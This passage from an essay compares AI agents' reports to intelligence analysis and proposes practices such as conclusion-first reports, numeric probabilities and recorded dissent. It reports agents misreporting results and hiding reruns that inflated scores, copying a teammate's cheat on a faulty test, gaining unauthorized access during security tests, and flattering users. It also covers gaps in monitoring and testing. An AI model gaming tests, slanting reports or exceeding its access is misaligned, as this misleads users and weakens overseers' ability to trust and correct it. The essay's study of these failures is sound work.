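| Fitting the report to the reader | Ask what the user will decide, and write for that | Proposal |
| Rationed alerts | Interrupt only when the answer matters | Proposal |

### A report that hides two problems

An engineer at an online shop asks an agent to rewrite the software that pays refunds. If the work is sound, the engineer will switch the new version on that evening. During the day the agent sends 60 requests for permission, most of them to edit a file or run a test. Then it reports:

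> I've finished rewriting the refund system. I reorganized 14 files, replaced the retry logic with a more robust design, and added 38 tests. Of the 213 tests, 212 pass, and the remaining failure is a minor currency edge case in shared code. Retries rely on standard payment-provider behavior. The system should be ready for production.

Little of this is false, but an engineer who trusts it will switch the software on. The "minor currency edge case" is that refunds in Japanese yen come out 100 times too large. The new software resends a refund request when the payment company does not answer, and the phrase about "standard payment-provider behavior" hides the agent's assumption that the company will ignore the repeat. If the company pays both requests, some customers will get their money twice.

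Real agents have left out facts just as important. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips to invent a better method of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded, but Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no gain.

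The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives luck more chances to produce a good score. If chance alone varies scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will, on average, score about 1.5 points above the method's true performance. The transcripts show that both models recognized the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention them. Both write-ups explained their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods came from.

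Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups, though not directly untrue, left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The American white paper on Iraq also misled its readers by leaving out caveats. Owen and Bye could not tell how much the agents were cheating and how much they were confused, but a user needs to know about the reruns either way. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done.

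### Conclusion first

An agent will naturally open by saying it has finished, but this describes its own work rather than the user's decision, and it often overstates how much the agent has done. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average. A user who receives work of that standard needs to know what is missing. In the refund example, the agent should open by saying that the software could pay some customers twice.

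Some experimental evidence supports keeping the rest short. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people in the United States saw a model's answers to quiz questions and estimated how likely each was to be right. In one set of experiments, the explanations came in three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest had about nine, giving only the answer and a level of confidence.

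People trusted longer explanations more, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. People scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference too small to be meaningful. The details about reorganized files and 38 new tests in the refund report could likewise make the engineer more confident without helping them judge whether the software works.

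Each explanation opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and these phrases strongly affected how much people trusted the answer. Readers therefore notice doubt when it is expressed in the opening words. The researchers did not test whether readers would notice it less if it came later.

An agent that shortens its report without knowing what decision the user faces can cut the caveat that matters to that decision, as happened in the Marovian example.

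### Defined probability terms

An agent that writes "this will probably work" leaves its user to guess the odds, as Kent's colleagues left the State Department to guess. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models what number from 0 to 100 each of 11 probability words stood for, ten times per word, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

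The models ranked the words in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other words higher numbers than people do, especially "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. "Possible" is a poor choice in any report, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

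People and models also differ on pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were symmetrical, their probabilities would add up to 100%, as 80% and 20% do. People's averages for the two words add up to only 85%, and the models' to about 96%, so the models' numbers are about five points higher per word on average. This greater symmetry makes the models slightly worse at matching what a human reader will understand.

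Asking the models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent across attempts, but increased the differences between models. This could cause problems in a team of agents built on models from different companies. In another test, a model had to choose a word for a number and then, in a separate query, give a number for that word. Leading models gave a number close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance.

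These tests used single words without context. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described something they believed to be true. The effect was much larger than in people. An agent that summarizes another agent's report could therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability than the other agent meant because it agrees with the claim. Such errors could compound, as they can between intelligence agencies.

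An agent can avoid most of this by writing the number beside the word, the format that worked best for Wintle's human readers. It can also log every estimate and its outcome so that the user can calculate a Brier score. This suits software work, where many estimates are about tests that pass or fail within hours. An agent could build a record in a week that would take an analyst who forecasts coups many years. Until the agent has that record, "about 70%" may look more reliable than the judgment behind it.

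### Separate confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, but users normally have to judge the model's confidence from its words. Steyvers and colleagues compared the internal probabilities with the confidence estimates of 122 people who had read ordinary explanations. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one.

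| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. The researchers then simulated a better system by taking the experiments with "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" and keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this selection, people's trust followed the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at spotting wrong answers.

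The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, however. Most were not experts, and learning that an answer is doubtful does not tell someone the right one. An agent's user can often follow up on a doubtful answer by ordering another test or asking a colleague. The models in this study are now old, and a quiz answer is much simpler than a day's work. The result supports matching an agent's wording to its internal confidence, but does not show that current agents do this.

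An agent's own statement of how sure it is may be of little use. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which models' stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 overestimated how likely learners were to get steps in a problem right, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 when it had more context. Its estimates were hardly any higher for the steps learners got right than for the ones they got wrong. Yet when the researchers repeated the exercise, the model gave much the same estimates. These were predictions about students, not about the model's own work, but they show that a model can be consistently wrong, so an agent that repeats its answer when it asks itself again has not found a second source for the claim.

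For these reasons, an agent should probably not rate its confidence as low, moderate or high, a scale that has confused human readers too. It could instead describe its evidence with statements such as "I ran this", "I read this in the documentation" and "I assumed this". It should also say whether a further check is possible and how long it would take, which is what Obama needed to know about the compound in Abbottabad. These statements can still be false, so each "I ran this" should link to an automatic log of the run that the agent cannot edit.

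### Recorded dissent

Many agents can have a second model review their work, and large jobs often involve several agents. If the models settle a disagreement among themselves and report only the result, the user never learns of the objection, like a president who heard only the CIA's view of the aluminum tubes. The agent could instead put the objection next to the claim it disputes, along with the reason for it, a test that would settle it, and how it affects the user's decision.

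An agent working alone can report the alternatives it rejected. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a similar practice for intelligence analysts, who could use AI tools to record each step of their analysis in a log that colleagues can search and audit. Analysts consider other explanations and weigh the biases of their sources, but the finished paper usually omits this work.

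A log is useful to an investigator, but a busy user will not read it, so one or two important objections still have to appear in the report. Choosing them is hard. If a reviewer is told to find fault, the user may learn to skip its comments, as readers can with a devil's advocate. Two copies of one model may share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. A model from another company may have different weaknesses, though as Petridis and colleagues found, it may also use "likely" in a slightly different sense. In either case the report should name the models, so that readers don't mistake copies of one model for independent reviewers.

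### Fitting the report to the reader

An agent can tailor a report to one reader with less effort than the staff of the President's Daily Brief can. It could ask what the user is going to decide, how much they know about the subject and how long they have to read. It could then give the engineer, the head of customer service and the finance director separate reports on the refund software.

Readers without specialist knowledge need the most help. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. This was not simply careless, because when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. An expert can catch an error by reading an explanation, but a beginner needs something they can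 check without expertise, such as a sample refund with the amount the customer should receive.

An agent can adapt the form of its report to the user, as briefers do with the president's brief, but it should not change the findings. Like a briefer, an agent that adapts to its user could learn to soften bad news. A tester can check for this by having the agent report the same work to several invented users, including one who wants good news. Every version should include the double payments. This test costs a few cents to run on an agent, but it would be impractical with a human analyst.

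### Rationed alerts

Agents often stop to ask permission before they act. This protects the user only if the user reads the requests. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a day, and two of them, at random times, would do serious damage. If reading each one properly takes 30 seconds, reading them all takes 100 minutes. There is a 56% chance that the first 50 requests are all harmless, so many users will come to assume that clicking "approve" is safe before they see a dangerous request.

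If the agent asks only before actions it cannot undo, it might send ten requests, which take five minutes to read. Suppose this rule misses one of the two dangerous actions. A user who reads the ten requests will still stop the other one, while a user who approves all 200 by habit will stop neither. The longer list is better only for a user who reads all of it.

In the refund example, one of the agent's 60 requests was for the password to the payment company's test system, where it could have checked what happens to a repeated refund. By then the engineer was approving requests without reading them and never sent the password.

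Under Directive 203, ODNI requires a daily crisis report to note any judgment that has changed, but not to confirm that the others still stand. An AI agent could follow the same rule in its progress updates. Silence might then mean either that the work is going well or that the agent has stopped, so the user needs a simple sign that it is still running.

The greater danger is that the agent wrongly classes an action as harmless and does not ask for approval. People should therefore write the list of actions that need approval, and separate software should enforce it. A company can also measure how often users approve requests out of habit by occasionally inserting one that any attentive user would refuse, with the action disabled. If most users approve it, the approval requests offer little protection.

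### The report rewritten

Suppose the agent had asked the engineer about the password and nothing else that day, had received no reply, and had carried on with work that it could still undo. Its report could then read:

> The new refund software is finished, but it could pay some customers twice because it resends a refund request if the payment company doesn't answer. I assumed the company ignores the repeat. Its documentation confirms this for payments but doesn't mention refunds, and I haven't tested it. I think the assumption is likely to hold (about 70%), but if it doesn't, we could lose about $1,000 a day. The model that reviewed my code predicted that the company would pay both requests, because the refund guide tells shops to check before resending. Sending two identical requests to the company's test system would settle this in ten minutes, but I still need the password I asked you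 for at 11:40. One test fails because refunds in yen come out 100 times too large. The fault is in shared code I wasn't allowed to change, so yen refunds would have to stay on the old software until someone fixes it. The other 212 tests pass, and every run is in the log.

The engineer can now see that switching the software on tonight has an expected cost of about $300 a day (30% of $1,000), and that ten minutes' work would resolve the uncertainty. The table shows which practice each change follows.

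| Bad report | Better report | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| "Successfully completed" | Finished, but could pay some customers twice | Conclusion first |
| "Should be ready" | "Likely to hold (about 70%)" | Defined probability terms |
| "Standard payment-provider behavior" | An untested assumption, and what the documentation does and does not cover | Separate confidence |
| No mention of a review | The reviewer's objection, its reason and a test | Recorded dissent |
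| "Minor currency edge case" | What happens to yen refunds, and what the shop would have to do | Fitting the report to the reader |
| 60 requests during the day | One request, repeated in the report because it is still open | Rationed alerts |

The better report is about three times as long, and the experiments on length suggest that this alone could make it more persuasive. But most of the extra words explain what could go wrong, so they may reduce trust instead. A company could test this by giving each version to half of a group of engineers and counting how many in each half switched the software on without the ten-minute check.

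### AI drafting inside the intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have themselves begun to give this kind of writing to AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, describing the report as written without human involvement.

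Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Semafor reports that the CIA plans to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency must not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

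Ellis promised that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them. But drafting key judgments involves deciding which caveats a hurried reader will see, and the 2002 Iraq estimate went wrong there. Software can more safely check a draft against the standards. It can easily detect that a judgment has no probability or that a sentence mixes likelihood with confidence, though it may not identify which missing caveat would have changed the reader's mind.

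ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the main rules. Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Recipients must be told when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example by a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically, and the systems must allow analysts to meet the standards of Directive 203. A separate standard covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and the systems behind it, according to Federal News Network.

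A watermark shows that AI contributed to a document, but not whether it corrected the punctuation or chose the main conclusion. To find out, an investigator would need the earlier drafts. The National Archives' government-wide *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* allows agencies to destroy some AI-related records once they are no longer needed or a later version exists. That makes sense for routine drafts, but destroying a draft of key judgments could erase the evidence of when a caveat disappeared. The Cipher Brief's proposed log would keep that evidence.

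The CIA could test its drafting tools by giving them old estimates with the key judgments removed and checking which caveats they keep in their summaries. The 2002 estimate on Iraq would be a poor choice, because the models were probably trained on many accounts of what went wrong with it. Estimates that are still classified would make a fairer test.

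## Where AI agents differ from intelligence analysts

If one of the CIA's drafting tools leaves out a caveat, an analyst can put it back before the paper reaches a minister, but an AI agent that reports straight to its user has nobody to do this. It also differs from an analyst in what it does, where its habits come from and how thoroughly other people can test it. Some of these differences weaken the comparison with intelligence work, and a few make the agent easier to trust than an analyst.

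### Reporting on its own conduct

Analysts assess foreign governments and leave action to others, but agents normally assess their own work. The agent in the refund example wrote the software and then told the engineer how good it was. A similar arrangement in an intelligence service is a lapse, as at the Bay of Pigs, when Richard Bissell ran the operation and also told Kennedy how likely it was to succeed.

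In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how models judge actions they have just taken. Across four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, models failed to report a risky or faulty action more often when it came from their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that the action was its own did not produce the bias.

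A developer can have a fresh copy of the model, which has seen none of the conversation, judge the work, whereas a human author can't forget having written a paper. But developers often test these checkers on fixed examples that the models did not produce, and Khullar and colleagues warn that such tests make the checkers look more reliable than they are in use.

A user also needs to know what the agent did while carrying out the task. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A report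 that covered only whether the model had found the data would have left out the most important event. Directive 203 gives little help here because ODNI wrote it for judgments about the world, not for an author's account of its own actions.

### Copies that share mistakes

Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to share far more mistakes than separate intelligence agencies do. Agencies do share some, and most of them were wrong about Iraq's weapons. But the Energy Department's dissent on Iraq's aluminum tubes was valuable because the department had its own nuclear experts, who had studied the question separately from the CIA.

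Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right (64/68). Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other has a 90% chance of being wrong too. They are then both right 78% of the time and both wrong 18% of the time, so an answer they agree on has an 81% chance of being right (78/96), about one percentage point better than one reviewer's answer alone.

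Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The vote may have fallen short partly because it included weaker models, but the frequent agreement on wrong answers suggests that the models also share misconceptions.

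Using a second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. That pair was an extreme case, and the models are now old. But more accurate models tended to share more errors, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

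Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. Agents in teams could read a record that showed their teammates' code and, usually, whether the system had accepted it.

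The table combines several of the experiments, all with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
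| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

The honest agent's warning works like a dissent note, and it was far more effective before the system had approved the cheat than afterward. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they object to a draft that already contains the majority's view, as the Department of Energy did in 2002. More warnings also reduced cheating. When a cheat had no label, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat if nobody warned them, 12 if they got one warning, and 2 if they got two.

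Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The experiments did not compare a team of copies with a team of different models, so they can't show how much the shared training contributed. Cheating was also not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

A user who hears from 20 agents that a method works may be hearing about one mistake 20 times. A president who read five daily items from one source had the same problem, but it is worse with agents because their reports can look like separate work. In one of Vaid's experiments, for example, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

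### Careers and professional norms

Analysts have reasons to be honest that don't depend on the paper they are writing. US law requires them to be objective, colleagues remember who was careless, and in 2002 a CIA employee who thought a paper misleading could complain in confidence to an ombudsman. Analysts also have career reasons to hedge or to avoid subjects that annoy a president, and Mike Collins lost his post despite the legal protections.

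An agent has no career, so it should have less reason than an analyst to call every judgment "moderate" for fear of blame, but it also has no reputation among colleagues to lose. Rules and penalties can still influence it if they appear in the text it reads. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had rejected a previously accepted cheat and penalized the teammate responsible, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The penalty seems to have deterred some agents, but the line also withdrew the system's approval of the cheat, which may have mattered more.

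An agent lacks some of an analyst's motives to slant a report, but it also lacks some of the restraints that keep an analyst from doing so. Its habits come mostly from training, which the user did not choose and usually can't inspect.

### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. Many researchers have blamed it on preference training, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by measuring sycophancy in three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) after each stage of training. The models' developers had published versions from every stage.

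The researchers ran three tests. The first measured how often a model gave up a correct answer to a math or medical question for a wrong one as objections grew more forceful. The second measured how often a model sided with an opinion the user had stated. In the third, a model gave personal advice, sometimes to people whom an online forum had already judged to be in the wrong, and the researchers checked whether it comforted the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The table gives the average scores for the three models, where higher means more sycophantic.

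| Test | After learning from general text | After learning from example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the OLMo 3 model, agreement with users' opinions rose by almost 12 points in a later stage, which rewards answers that software can check. The researchers conclude that developers should look at the example answers they choose as well as at people's preferences.

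*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its main result is conditional. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. That condition may have held only some of the time in the models that Yang and colleagues studied. Neither work shows how sycophantic the largest commercial agents are, or whether a model that agrees with a user's politics will also understate the problems in a report on broken software.

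Users are unlikely to correct an agent that flatters them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They also became less willing to repair the personal conflict they had asked about. The surveys of intelligence readers measured satisfaction, and a company that judged its agents the same way would tend to choose the ones that flatter.

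Analysts and AI agents are both under pressure to please, but they acquire the habit differently. Analysts learn what a president dislikes by watching what happens to people who say it. A model can acquire the habit during training, before anyone uses it, so even a user who sincerely asks for bad news may not get it.

### Who knows more

An analyst knows more than the principal about one subject, such as Soviet missiles. The principal usually knows more about politics and what the government is about to do, and sometimes about a foreign leader's latest views, as George W. Bush did. This protects the principal a little, because any brief will touch on things the principal knows better.

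An agent may come to know more than its user about almost everything in its report, including the user's own field. The user then has fewer chances to catch a mistake. The agent's explanation also becomes weaker evidence that its conclusion is right, because a more capable agent could choose, from many true statements, the ones most likely to convince its user. Graybeal could convince Kennedy by pointing to the length of a missile, and it helped that an analyst with that evidence had few arguments to choose from.

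Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations can be more persuasive without being more informative, even when nobody designed them to persuade. Briefers guess what works by watching a reader's face, but a developer could train a model on the reactions of millions of users. The model could then become good at winning approval without anyone intending it.

This difference weakens the comparison, and it will matter more as models improve. Part of the old division of labor remains, because an agent can't learn how much risk a shop's owners are willing to take just by knowing more about refunds.

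### Questions, reruns and records

Agents have several advantages over analysts, and nearly all of them come from the low cost of asking again.

Bush had to wait weeks for a deep dive, but a user can question an agent at length at any time. The agent may give way even when it is right. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the finished models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones at an average rate of 52% when someone pushed back, so an agent that changes its mind has not necessarily found an error. The user should ask for the evidence without hinting at a preferred answer, and can put the same question to a fresh copy of the agent that has not heard the objection.

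Testers can also run an agent on the same task many times, whereas an analyst can't repeat the same week. The UK institute saw Mythos 5 exceed its instructions in 21% of 43 runs. If it had looked at only one run, chosen at random, it would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five runs, the chance would still have been about 31%. A company could use reruns to check an agent's reports as well, by planting a known fault in some software and counting how often the agent mentions it.

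Such tests work only if they resemble real use. Vaid's agents cheated 7% of the time when alone and 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, so a company that tested them only in isolation would have badly underestimated their cheating. Models may also recognize a test and behave better than usual. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, raised this as a weakness of Anthropic's safety tests in a March review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

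An agency can rarely reconstruct everything an analyst read and considered, but a company can record every step an agent takes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

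No intelligence service could examine its analysts' work on that scale. But the first search missed an incident because it did not cover the right transcripts, and in the second a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models. If the models share a blind spot about what counts as serious, the reviewer would pass over evidence that is in the log. People could check for this by reading a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared.

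An agent can also build up a forecasting record quickly. If a perfectly calibrated author rates 50 events at 70%, the share that happen will usually fall between 57% and 83%, so readers can't learn much about an author's calibration from 50 forecasts. With 1,000 events, the range narrows to between 67% and 73%. An agent could make that many forecasts in a day, but the record applies only to similar questions. Thousands of forecasts about whether tests will pass are little help in judging how well the agent predicts customer complaints. The developer may also replace the model with a new version before the record is long enough to use.

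### The case for the comparison

One argument for having agents borrow from intelligence analysts is that their readers have similar limits. An engineer reading an agent's report, like a minister reading a briefing, has a few minutes and limited knowledge, and can misread "unlikely" or miss a buried caveat whether a person or an AI wrote it.

As far as anyone could establish, honest people also wrote most of the bad reports of the past. The British dossier and the American white paper lost caveats, and an agent that means no harm can lose them just as easily. The same rules would help it.

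Intelligence agencies have never relied on honesty alone, because honest people can fool themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the unauthorized access partly to "motivated reasoning" by its models, along with poor security and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The CIA had a similar failing when it tested the aluminum tubes without the Energy Department. Outside tests and recorded objections helped counter that failing in 2002 and could help with AI agents now.

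### The assumption of an honest author

Comparing AI agents to analysts misleads most when the author can't be trusted, because analysts' rules mainly cover how an honest person should write. The author writes every safeguard in the report, so an agent that had learned to win approval by any means could put its conclusion first, write "about 70%" beside "likely", add a harmless caveat and quote a mild objection. Its report would look more reliable than a clumsy but honest one. A person's careful report is some evidence of effort, but a model can produce the same format without having done the work.

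Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely" in the company's own current models. (Misalignment means having goals or habits that conflict with what the developer intended.) The four supporting arguments draw on earlier models, deliberately flawed training, the models' actual training, and tests of the models. Each reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Models' ability to recognize tests could be such a weakness, since it would affect the evidence from earlier models as well as the new tests. The report lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

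METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if the risk were higher.

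The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though METR says that nothing was redacted and that none of its conclusions changed. More access might have produced a firmer answer, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to do well on the tests.

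METR's partial reassurance is also about catastrophe. A model too limited to cause a catastrophe can still slant a progress report, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not review how honestly Anthropic's models describe their work to users. For now, outsiders can't rule out that an agent has bad motives, and they have little evidence of how often such motives would affect an ordinary report.

This uncertainty matters little for putting the conclusion first, which helps the reader of a truthful report and does little extra harm in a false one. It matters more for statements such as "I ran this" and "the reviewer objected", because the reader can't put much weight on them without evidence that the agent doesn't control. The engineer can send two identical refund requests to the test system without deciding whether the agent is honest. A minister who asks an agent whether a rebel army will attack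 the capital can't run such a test, and would have to rely on the agent's record with similar questions and on sources that the agent did not choose.
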